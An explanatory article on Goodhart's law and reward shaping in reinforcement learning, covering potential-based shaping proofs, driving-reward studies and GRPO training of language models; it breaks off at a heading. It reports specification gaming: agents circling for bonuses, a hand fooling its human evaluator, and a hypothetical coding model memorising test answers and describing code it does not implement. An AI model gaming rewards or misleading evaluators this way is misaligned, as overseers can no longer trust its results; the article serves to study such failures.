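# Goodhart's law and reward shaping in reinforcement learning

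## What are reward functions, reward shaping and Goodhart's law?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a number called the reward. The system's designers write a reward function, a rule that calculates this number from what the system does. They choose the rule to represent something they want, such as a robot that stacks blocks or a program that works, but it rarely captures everything they had in mind. Designers often add further rewards to speed up learning or to cover more of what they care about, and training then raises the total in ways they did not intend. By the 1970s, economists and social scientists had encountered the same problem with official statistics. Its best-known name, Goodhart's law, comes from British monetary policy.

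### States, actions and return

The Markov decision process is the usual mathematical model of a reinforcement-learning problem. It consists of a set of states (the situations the learner can be in), a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, and a reward function R that assigns a number to each action in each state. For a robot in a maze, the state is the square it stands on and the actions are moves to neighbouring squares. The reward might be 1 for the move that reaches the exit and 0 for every other move. The learner's policy is its rule for choosing actions, which may specify one action for each state or a probability for each action in each state.

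Rewards arrive one step at a time, so comparing whole runs requires a single total. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard definition, the discounted return:

G = R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + …

Here s₀ and a₀ are the first state and action, s₁ and a₁ the next, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines the weight given to later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that comes after ten steps adds about 0.35 to the return, and one that comes after fifty steps adds about 0.005. With γ = 0.99, the reward at fifty steps still adds about 0.6. Since chance can affect both the learner's choices and their results, training aims to maximize the expected return, the average of G over the runs that a policy produces. A policy with the highest possible expected return is optimal, and a problem can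 have several optimal policies.

The designers' wishes affect this calculation only through R. The intended objective is what the designers want, whether or not they can measure it. Karwowski and colleagues argue that for complex tasks it is often better to regard the reward function as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the objective, than as the objective itself. They compare it to an exam, where marks normally correlate with knowledge of the subject, but a student with a strong enough incentive can also raise them by cheating. Similarly, a proxy can agree with the objective on every policy the designers have examined but disagree with it on a policy that training finds later.

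### Why designers add rewards

The maze robot receives no reward until it reaches the exit. Suppose the exit is twenty moves away, the robot has four possible moves at each step, and only one sequence of moves leads out. A robot that moves at random succeeds about once in 1.1 trillion attempts. Every failed run scores zero, so the scores don't show which failed runs came closest to the exit.

A version of this problem occurs in language model training. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes the rewards from automatic checkers as sparse and terminal, meaning that they often come only after the model has written a complete answer. A program with one wrong line can score zero, the same as a page of nonsense.

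Reward shaping, the usual remedy, adds rewards for intermediate progress, such as a small bonus whenever the robot moves nearer the exit. The bonuses serve as hints towards the same goal, but they can still mislead. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) warn in *Specification gaming* that a shaping reward can change the optimal policy unless it is potential-based, and they cite a boat in a racing game that circled to collect bonuses instead of finishing the race. A potential-based reward equals the discounted change in a score assigned to each state, and it leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

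A composite reward is also a sum of terms, but it combines measures of several things that the designers want for their own sake, such as a program's correctness and speed. One way to distinguish it from a shaped reward is to ask whether the extra term would still matter once the learner had mastered the main task. How directly a robot approached the exit on earlier attempts doesn't matter if it now gets out every time, but people who want documented programs still want them after the model has learned to write correct ones.

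The difference matters because the guarantee for potential-based shaping applies only to hints. Under the guarantee, the best policies with the extra term are the same as the best policies without it. Designers who add a documentation score want the best policy to change from one that writes undocumented programs to one that documents them, so a term that met the guarantee would defeat their purpose. The guarantee also doesn't help them decide how much weight to give documentation relative to speed.

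The same formula can be a shaping reward or part of the true objective. Partial credit for each test a program passes may be there only to guide learning toward passing all of them, or it may mean that the designers see some value in a program that passes nine tests in ten. Until they decide which they intend, they cannot say whether a policy that stops improving at nine in ten has gone wrong.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

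In 1971 the British monetary authorities replaced direct ceilings on bank lending with a system that relied on competition and interest rates. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, had helped estimate how the demand for money had depended on other economic quantities. After the reform, M3, a broad measure of money, grew far faster than those estimates implied, at an annual rate of almost 30% over six months of 1973.

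Goodhart (2014), in *Competition and Credit Control*, traces much of the surprise to the gap between banks' lending and deposit rates. A cartel had kept this gap constant, so the statistical studies had left it out. Once the banks began to compete, the gap narrowed and at times turned negative, and a company could then profit by borrowing money and depositing it again. Goodhart judged much of the growth in M3 artificial and of little significance for the real economy. The old relationship had held only under conditions that the new policy removed.

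Goodhart drew a general lesson in a 1975 paper for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference, later republished as *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). He wrote that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once policymakers put pressure on it "for control purposes". According to Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*, he regards the line as a throwaway remark. In a lecture, *Whatever became of the Monetary Aggregates?* (2007), he argued that the money supply could still warn of trouble ahead, even though it had failed as a target, and that economists had gone too far in neglecting it.

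The most quoted version came later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. In *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 paper on audit in British universities, she wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was taking up a formulation that Keith Hoskin had published the year before, and her example was degree results. The more everyone expects students to get an upper second, the less that result distinguishes one student from another. Her version is easier to remember than Goodhart's, but also easier to overstate, because it describes the measure itself rather than a relationship between quantities and omits his qualifier "tend to".

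The American psychologist Donald Campbell had reached a similar conclusion about social statistics, and in the 1970s he backed it with cases. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is supposed to monitor. For example, Campbell thought that achievement tests may be good indicators of what pupils know as long as teachers aim at general competence, but that when the scores become the goal, they lose their value as indicators and also damage the teaching. In an experiment in Texarkana, outside contractors taught pupils who had fallen behind, and their pay depended on the pupils' gains in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to specific questions on the final test, and defended themselves by arguing that higher scores on that test were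 the agreed goal.

In these cases people respond to a measure that somebody else has set. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, model a modern example in which a statistician publishes a prediction formula and the people it scores then alter their data. In their model people have the most reason to manipulate the variables with the largest weights. In reinforcement learning the training procedure itself searches for policies that score well, so the problem can arise without people responding to the measure. Karwowski and colleagues restate the law for this setting, saying that optimising a proxy at first improves results on the true objective, but beyond some point makes them worse. This is a stronger claim than Goodhart's, since a measure can become uninformative without anything getting worse. The decline can have several causes, from selecting policies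 that scored well by chance to deliberate gaming.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking, also called "specification gaming", means getting high reward in a way that defeats the intended objective. Krakovna and colleagues define it as behaviour that satisfies "the literal specification of an objective" without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their examples, a robot arm was supposed to place a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm raised that face and earned the reward by turning the block upside down instead of lifting it.

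The learning algorithm had worked correctly. Krakovna and colleagues point out that someone testing algorithms on a video game might welcome such a shortcut as a sign of a good optimiser, while someone who needs the blocks stacked must fix the reward. They add that better algorithms can make the fault more serious, since a weak learner may never find the loophole. The word "hacking" does not imply intent, because the arm could miss its designers' goal without having any representation of it.

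### How language models train on verifiable rewards

A language model fits the framework above if each token it writes (a word or part of a word) is an action and the text so far is the state. Its policy is the set of probabilities with which it chooses the next token. In earlier training from human feedback, the reward came from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. Training with verifiable rewards, a name *Tulu 3* (2024) gave to one stage of its open training recipe, replaces that second model with an automatic check, such as comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running a program against a set of tests. In the version *DéjàQ* (2026) sets out, an output earns 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model at the start of training. The penalty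 is a constant, β, times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the reference, so a larger β keeps the model closer to it. The method suits tasks whose outputs take little compute to check. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) contrasts running code with judging a proposal for AI research, where a single score can require a compute-intensive training experiment.

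Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is a common way to turn these scores into changes in the model. It first appeared in the training recipe for a model called DeepSeekMath. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how well the model should expect to do. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), that network is typically as large as the model itself, and removing it roughly halves the memory and computation that training needs. GRPO instead samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and compares them with one another. As *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) sets out, output i, with reward rᵢ, receives the advantage

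Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose the model writes eight programs for one problem and two pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing program has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the passing programs more likely and those of the failing programs less likely, with a limit on how much one step can change them. Every token in a program has the same advantage, so a pointless line in a passing program is reinforced as much as the line that solved the problem.

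The formula also shows why learning can stall with a single pass-or-fail reward. If all eight programs fail, or all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, a limitation that *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) notes. An extra reward for speed or documentation would make the scores differ again, so the model would resume learning, but it would learn from that group only how to raise the extra reward.

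### The running example: a coding model

Consider a model that learns to write programs under a composite reward with three measures:

R = w₁ × (share of tests passed) + w₂ × (speed score) + w₃ × (documentation score)

The designers choose the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃. The speed score rises as the program's running time falls. The documentation score might be the share of functions that have a written description, or it might be a rubric reward, which is a grade that another language model gives the program based on a list of criteria. The designers want programs that are correct, fast and easy for other people to read and maintain.

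| Measure | What it stands for | One thing it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | The program is correct | Inputs that no test covers |
| Running time | The program is efficient | How the time grows on inputs larger than those in the timing run |
| Documentation | Other programmers can understand and change the program | Whether the description is true of the code |

All three terms are goals in their own right, so the guarantee for potential-based shaping does not apply to their sum. A single program can also have all the faults that the three measures miss. A sorting program might store the answer for each list in the test set, return it almost instantly, and include a clear description of a sorting method that its code does not implement. It would earn full marks on all three measures but could not sort a new list.

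## How have shaped rewards gone wrong in practice?

### Bonuses that a learner can collect repeatedly

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned reward while heading towards the goal and lost none while heading back.

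Klassen's talk *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), which quotes the bicycle paper, reduces the problem to a row of positions with the goal at the right-hand end. Every ordinary move loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. The designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move to the right. A step right followed by a step left used to lose 2 points, but with the bonus it earns 1. The learner can earn the goal reward only once, so with unlimited time it scores higher by going back and forth than by finishing.

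Randløv and Alstrøm identified the fault as the missing penalty for driving away, and they went on to solve the whole task. The theorem behind potential-based shaping gives the exact penalty that removes any gain from circling.

That theorem comes from a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell, who also reported a similar failure in a soccer robot. Possession matters in soccer, so the robot's designers rewarded it for touching the ball. It learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. The designers meant the touches to lead to goals, but the robot received the reward whether or not it scored. The paper's remedy was potential-based shaping, under which the learner loses the bonus when it returns to where it started.

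OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar failure in which the training team had not added a bonus. The researchers trained a learner on the video game CoastRunners, in which most people try to finish a boat race quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives no points for progress round the course, only for hitting targets along the route. The researchers used this score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect success in the race. The learner found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

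Krakovna and colleagues call the points for these targets a shaping reward. The account from OpenAI, which ran the experiment, fits better with the main reward being wrong. The game's makers may have placed the targets to guide players round the course, but OpenAI used the game's score unchanged as the reward and had no separate reward for finishing. The guarantee for potential-based shaping does not help here, because the original reward was the problem. OpenAI did not report a fixed version. It suggested imitating human players, adding human feedback on the learner's runs, or inferring from many similar games that finishing is usually the goal.

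### Measures that a different outcome also satisfies

A robot arm that was supposed to stack a Lego block turned it over instead, though this did not let it collect a reward repeatedly. The arm was rewarded for the height of the block's bottom face, but only while it was not touching the block, which should have ruled out holding the block in the air. But an overturned block still earned the reward after the arm let go, and turning a block over is easier than placing it on another.

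Krakovna and colleagues treat this as a failure to specify the final outcome, separate from their discussion of shaping. They propose a fuller description, in which the red block's top face must be above its bottom face and its bottom face must line up with the top of the blue block, and note that a designer can easily miss one of these conditions. Replacing the hand-written rule with human judgement can fail in a similar way. In another of their examples, a simulated hand learning to grasp an object fooled the person evaluating it by hovering between the object and the camera.

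More recently, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, examined the published, standard rewards in HumanoidBench, a set of simulated tasks for a human-shaped robot. The walking reward multiplies terms for an upright, standing posture by terms for a speed near 1 metre per second and for low control effort. The crawling reward instead favours keeping the body low inside a tunnel. Two of the paper's authors watched clips of 67 trained policies. Nine policies earned more than 75 percent of the available reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural.

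A language model had written the rewards used to train those policies, so its rewards, rather than the benchmark's, could have caused the flailing. To check, the researchers wrote two policies by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much of the benchmark's reward as the nine trained policies. The conclusion about the benchmark's reward is therefore fairly secure, even though both raters were authors and knew the purpose of the study.

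The same paper gives another example from Assistax, a set of simulated care tasks. A policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the supplied reward, which includes terms for contact force. But at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain.

### Faults in the simulator

Sometimes a reasonable reward fails because the simulator doesn't behave like the real world. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that should have learned to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They trace the fault to wrong assumptions about the simulator's physics. Correcting the physics would remove this trick, but they argue that the same kind of error can occur outside simulators. For example, the designers of a traffic-routing system might wrongly assume that its software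 has no bugs the system could exploit.

| Case | Cause | Where the fault lay | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | Repeatable bonus | Shaping | Penalise driving away; the designers later solved the task |
| Soccer robot | Repeatable bonus | Shaping | Potential-based bonus, proposed as a general rule |
| Boat race | Repeatable bonus | Main reward, though Krakovna and colleagues call it shaping | Demonstrations, feedback or transfer from other games, all only suggested |
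| Lego block | Another outcome fits the measure | Main reward | Fuller description of a stacked block, proposed afterwards |
| Humanoid walking and crawling | Another outcome fits the measure | Main reward | Include naturalness in the objective or the feedback, only suggested |
| Sliding walker | Simulator fault | Assumptions about physics | Correct the physics |

Only the bicycle and the soccer robot are clear failures of shaping. In both, the designers could have removed the bonus and still had a correct reward, though learning from it would have been slow. The boat race is a less clear case because the points for targets were its only reward.

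### Flaws in published driving rewards

These cases show what can happen, but people noticed them because they were striking. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, instead gathered 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, including every one they could find from leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They studied ten closely, usually with help from the original researchers, and used eight checks to look for flaws in the rewards.

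They were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used reward shaping, and thought another two arguably did. The shaping terms rewarded habits such as staying near the centre of the lane, not changing lanes, or steering straight. These habits are usually part of good driving, but a car sometimes needs to change lanes to get away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Eight of the 13 were among the papers they studied closely. None of the eight separated its shaping terms from its true reward or discussed a guarantee that the terms were safe, and only two acknowledged shaping at all. One of those two reported that its cars did not take the best path round the track, partly because the reward kept them in the middle.

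Knox and colleagues also compared two trips, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. They could calculate the total reward for both trips in nine of the ten papers, and in seven of those nine, the trip with the crash scored higher.

The remaining two rewards ranked the trips correctly, so Knox and colleagues calculated how often a policy could crash under each reward and still score better than staying parked. Suppose a completed trip earns 10 points, staying parked earns 0, and a crash earns −90. A policy that crashes on one trip in ten and completes the rest averages zero, the same as staying parked, so any safer policy scores better than not driving. They converted this break-even point into kilometres per collision and compared it with American accident figures. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a policy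 could crash 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old and still score better than not driving.

These numbers describe the rewards, not how trained cars behave. The calculation leaves out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. Most of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping compared their policies by measures other than total reward, which makes it hard to tell whether a collision came from the reward or from incomplete learning. The crash result is also mostly about main rewards rather than shaping, because progress and collisions both matter in themselves and the problem is their relative weights.

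A practical argument for the lenient penalties is that if the crash penalty is too large, an agent that still drives badly may correctly learn that staying still earns more reward, and then never improve. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but think designers can address it explicitly, either by starting from a policy that already drives fairly well or by starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. The small initial penalty is then a temporary form of shaping that ends before anyone relies on the car.

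Later work has tried to make such checks easier to apply. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that it is impractical to check by hand whether a driving reward encourages unwanted behaviour, and calls for automatic validation. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a metric for how well a reward agrees with a person's preferences between sets of possible runs, but acknowledges that the metric will mislead if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes.

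### How experts design rewards by trial and error

Eight of the driving research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All eight had chosen some terms, trained a policy, and then kept adjusting the terms or their weights until the driving was satisfactory. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experienced practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92 percent had used trial and error to design their most recent reward.

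They watched 30 people do this to see what the process produces. The participants, mostly doctoral students, came from four American research universities. Each had an hour to train a learner in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The learner had to avoid hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible, but it could eat only when it was not thirsty. A reward function consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have specified the task exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. Even so, 97 percent of participants shaped their rewards.

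Booth and colleagues then calculated the best policy for each submitted reward and checked whether it did as well at the real task as the best policy for the exact reward. It did for 25 of the 30 rewards when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but for only 14 when they were in opposite corners. The other 16, or 53 percent, therefore failed to encode the task in at least one layout. Longer training would not fix the problem, because even an agent that perfectly optimized one of these rewards would do the wrong thing.

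Most participants (83 percent) chose rewards by ranking the four conditions from best to worst and giving the better ones higher numbers. One assigned 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and negative amounts for the other two. Under this reward, the agent's best policy is to stand at the water and drink for the whole run, collecting 0.3 at every step, much as the bicycle collected a little reward on every lap. Only 30 percent of participants mentioned how rewards would add up over time.

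A correct reward can also be overfit, which Booth and colleagues define as doing well with the algorithm and settings its designer used but worse than some alternative across a wider range of them. They looked at 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in at least the easy layouts. Fifteen of them (68 percent) had earlier tried a reward that did substantially better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant abandoned a reward that scored about 138,000 over a full training run with the DDQN algorithm in favour of one that scored about 1,000.

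The 68 percent figure depends on a broad definition of overfitting. The earlier reward had to win by only 20,000 points over 5,000 training episodes, an average of four more steps without hunger per 200-step episode, and winning with one of the three algorithms was enough. The test also didn't account for the algorithm and settings that the participant had submitted with the reward. Someone whose reward worked well with their own choices could still count as having overfit, although the definition is partly meant to capture such cases.

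The computer experiments give firmer evidence. Booth and colleagues trained learners on 5,196 different rewards for the same grid world, ten times each, and ranked the rewards by how well the learners did at the real task. They repeated this with different discount factors and learning rates. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated, ranged from 0.04 to 0.12 between settings. Knowing which rewards worked best with one setting therefore barely helped predict which would work best with another.

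Those 5,196 rewards came from combining preset numbers, so many were ones no expert would choose. A second experiment used 107 rewards that participants had written and that encoded the task in the easy layouts. The rankings still agreed poorly between four learning algorithms, with tau between −0.08 and 0.25. For two of them, PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 simply rewarded each step without hunger. These results all come from a single grid world where the true objective was known exactly, which is rare in practice.

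Booth and colleagues recommend writing the reward twice, once to define the task and once as an adjustable setting that helps a particular algorithm learn. Knox and colleagues ask designers to keep the true reward and the shaping terms separate and to report results on both. Separating them wouldn't prevent a bad shaping term, but it would let designers see the shaped reward rising while the true reward stayed flat, as it would have with the bicycle that rode in circles.

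### How often does shaping work?

Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples of specification gaming by 2020. Their list shows how varied the failures are, but it leaves out the projects where a shaped reward worked without incident. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* observes that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on direct shaping, which does not guarantee that the optimal policies stay the same.

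The bicycle paper is itself a success, since its learner eventually balanced and reached the goal. Robot soccer has also improved since the robot that vibrated beside the ball. Researchers have trained a humanoid with 20 powered joints to play one-against-one soccer in simulation, using a small set of simple rewards. It learned to get up quickly after falls, turn, kick, and anticipate where the ball would go, and the trained policy then worked on real robots.

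Published successes are also a selected sample. Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, and suspect that trial and error had already removed them. Researchers normally publish only the final reward, so readers don't learn how many earlier versions failed.

Booth and colleagues' experiment comes closer to giving a failure rate, because they counted every participant's submission, and 14 of 30 rewards encoded the task in every layout. But the participants spent an hour on an unfamiliar grid world, which is not much like spending months on a robot. The 2026 study of reward design also counted both good and bad outcomes. Its raters judged that the robot largely completed the task in 75 clips, and that it did so in a markedly unnatural way in 11 of them, or 15 percent. The researchers had picked the clips to cover a wide range of scores, so the 15 percent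 applies to their sample and not to trained robots in general.

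## When can a reward be added without changing the best behaviour?

The bicycle rode in circles because it lost nothing for heading away from its goal. Ng, Harada and Russell worked out how much a learner must lose for going back. Designers first give every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher the closer the state seems to success. When the learner takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′, it receives an extra reward on top of the ordinary one:

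F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor. By the theorem, a policy is optimal with this extra reward if and only if it is optimal without it. Designers who choose a poor potential because they misjudge which states are promising may slow the learner down, but they won't change which policies are optimal.

### The proof

The proof uses a quantity Q\*(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. An optimal policy chooses an action with the highest Q\* in each state. The Bellman equation splits this return into the next reward and everything after it:

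Q\*(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q\*(s′, a′) ]

E is the average over the states that might come next, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The reward R now also depends on s′, the state in which the learner arrives. In Klassen's presentation of the proof, the first step is to subtract Φ(s) from both sides. Adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) inside the average then gives:

Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

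The two middle terms are the shaping reward F. If Q̂(s, a) stands for Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s), the equation becomes:

Q̂(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + F(s, a, s′) + γ max Q̂(s′, a′) ]

This is the Bellman equation for the same problem with reward R + F. When γ is below 1, the equation has only one solution, so Q̂ must be the optimal values of the shaped problem. In each state, the old and new values differ by Φ(s) for every action, so the best action stays the same.

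Shaping lowers every policy's expected return from state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so a policy that was 2 points short of the best is still 2 points short. If γ = 1, the theorem also requires that every policy eventually reach a final state that yields no more reward, and that the potential there be zero.

### A worked example

Four states, A, B, C and D, form a ring. At each step the learner can stay where it is or move one place clockwise, and either choice gives a reward of −1. From D it can also leave, which gives a reward of 100 and ends the run. The best plan from A is to move three times and then leave.

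Suppose γ = 0.99 and the designers add a flat bonus of 3 for every clockwise move. Each clockwise move now gives a reward of 2 instead of −1. A learner that circles forever gets a discounted return of 2 / (1 − 0.99) = 200. One that leaves at the first opportunity gets 2 + 1.98 + 1.96 + 97.03, or about 103, so the best policy is never to leave.

Suppose the designers assign potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 to A, B, C and D, and 0 to the exit. We set γ = 1 to keep the arithmetic simple.

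| Move | Flat bonus | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 3 | 3 |
| B to C | 3 | 3 |
| C to D | 3 | 3 |
| D back to A | 3 | −9 |
| D to the exit | 0 | −9 |

The first three moves earn the same bonuses as before, but the move from D back to A now carries a penalty that cancels them. The total reward for a lap is therefore −4, as it was originally. A learner that goes straight to the exit earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 91 = 97, the same as without shaping.

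With γ = 0.99, the four bonuses around the ring become 2.97, 2.94, 2.91 and −9, and their discounted sum is again zero. If the designer left γ out of the formula and rewarded only the change in potential, the learner would make a discounted gain of about 0.18 per lap. That is too little to matter here, but larger potentials would increase it.

### Why no other form is always safe

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that the formula is necessary, in a limited sense. For any other added reward, there is some environment and base reward where the addition makes a worse policy optimal. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, give a construction modelled on the 1999 proof. Their version covers games with several players, and ordinary reinforcement learning is the one-player case.

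The construction has three states. The learner can go from the first to the third directly or by a detour through the second. If the added reward is not a potential difference, the bonuses along the detour can differ from the bonus for the direct step by some amount Δ. The base reward is then Δ/2 for the direct step and zero for the detour. When Δ is positive, the direct step is better than the detour by Δ/2 under the base reward alone, but adding the bonuses makes it worse by Δ/2.

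Suppose each move earns a flat bonus of 3 and γ = 1. The detour earns 6 in bonuses and the direct step earns 3, so Δ is 3. If the base reward is 1.5 for the direct step and 0 for the detour, the direct step wins by 1.5 to 0 without the bonus and loses by 4.5 to 6 with it.

Designers who know their environment can safely add a wider range of rewards. In the ring with γ = 0.99, any flat bonus below 2 per move leaves the best policy unchanged, because circling then yields less than the 100 for leaving. If the reward for leaving were only 50, the limit would be 1.5, and a bonus of 1.8 would no longer be safe. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes all the changes to a reward that keep the same optimal policies in one known environment. There are many more of these than potential-based shaping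 allows, but they are defined by which actions are optimal in each state, and a designer who already knew that would have little need for hints.

### Shaping as a choice of starting values

The added reward still affects how the learner reaches the best policy. Many algorithms keep a table of Q-values, which are running estimates of the return from each action in each state, and correct one entry after every step. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two such learners. One receives potential-based rewards. The other receives only the ordinary reward, but its table starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s.

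Wiewiora proved that if the two learners have the same experiences, they make identical corrections, so their tables always differ by exactly Φ(s). They also choose actions with the same probabilities if their choices depend only on the differences between values within a state, as in almost all common methods. In the ring, adding the potential-based bonuses has the same effect as starting with estimates that are 3, 6 and 9 points higher in B, C and D. Experience gradually corrects these first guesses, so they affect the speed of learning but not its goal. For problems with a manageable list of states, Wiewiora advises setting the starting values instead of changing the reward.

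The equivalence also means that a poor potential can satisfy the theorem and still leave the learner with nothing useful after any realistic amount of training. If the starting values are too low in a task that requires reaching a goal, the time the learner needs to find the goal even once can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. With optimistic starting values, this time grows only polynomially in deterministic environments.

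### Choosing a potential

Ng, Harada and Russell tested their method on square grids with the start and the goal in opposite corners. According to Klassen, each step gave a reward of −1, and an attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. A learner heading for the goal would therefore move roughly 0.8 squares closer per step, so they set the potential of a square to minus its distance from the goal, divided by 0.8. On a ten-by-ten grid, the starting corner is 18 moves from the goal and has a potential of −22.5. They compared learners that used this potential, half of it, or none.

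In a second experiment, the learner had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential was −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where n is the number of flags collected and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal. Each flag therefore raised the potential by t/5, wherever the learner was. Klassen concludes that thinking in terms of potentials can help designers find useful shaping rewards.

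Both potentials were estimates of the best return the learner could still obtain from each state. If the designers knew this figure exactly and used it as the potential, an optimal action would always have an expected shaped reward of zero and any other action a negative one, so the learner would need to look only one step ahead. But as Lu and colleagues point out, designers can't calculate this potential without a full model of the environment, so in practice they have to approximate it.

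Even the ideal potential doesn't ensure fast learning. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gave it to learners on a 25-by-25 grid and varied only the starting Q-values. With starting values of 1 or −1, the learners had not converged after 100,000 training steps. With 0, they converged quickly but took much longer to become stable. A starting value of 1 means the learner has to try every action before it can recognise the best one. With −1, a mediocre action tried early can look better than the rest, so the learner keeps choosing it.

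To compensate for badly set starting values, Müller and Kudenko add a constant to the potential of every state except those where a run ends. This doesn't change which states the potential favours, though it can give the learner misleading signals about whether to end the run. They also show that a potential with a continuous range of values will sometimes penalise progress. With γ = 0.99, a learner in a state with potential 100 gets a negative bonus for any increase in potential smaller than about 1.01. The guarantee still holds, but the hint is less useful when the learner most needs it.

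Some recent projects use another model to supply the potential. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a model that interprets images, and relies on the fact that the theorem holds even if the potential is wrong. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) has a language model score states between 0 and 1. It contrasts this with Eureka and Text2Reward, in which a language model writes a general reward function that can change the optimal policy if it is bad. A bad potential gives the agent a misleading hint but leaves the optimal policy unchanged. This protection still depends on careful implementation, because according to the paper the shaping is no longer strictly potential-based if more than about 1 percent of the scores are malformed or out of range.

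*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) examines the less restricted approach and states that its own rewards, which include penalties for making no progress, are not guaranteed to leave the best behaviour unchanged. It notes that a bonus for reaching a milestone can change which run is best even if the learner can collect it only once. A bonus given at every step is more dangerous in a task that ends, because it can let the learner collect more reward by finishing later.

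### Where a run ends

Most training consists of separate runs that stop at a goal or after a fixed number of steps. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, added up the shaping rewards over a run of N steps and found that everything cancels except the first and last potentials:

shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(final state) − Φ(first state)

The learner's actions help determine its last state but not its first, so the middle term can change the best policy. In Grześ's example, the learner chooses between two exits. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the first is worth 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the learner does best by taking the exit with no reward of its own whenever γ is greater than 10/99, or about 0.1.

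The solution is to count the potential as zero wherever a run stops, including when it stops because of a time limit. That case is easy to overlook because the run may stop at an ordinary state in the middle of the task. The state can keep its usual potential in runs that pass through it. Without this rule, a learner in the ring that ran out of time at D would keep 9 points that it should have lost.

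### Potentials that change during training

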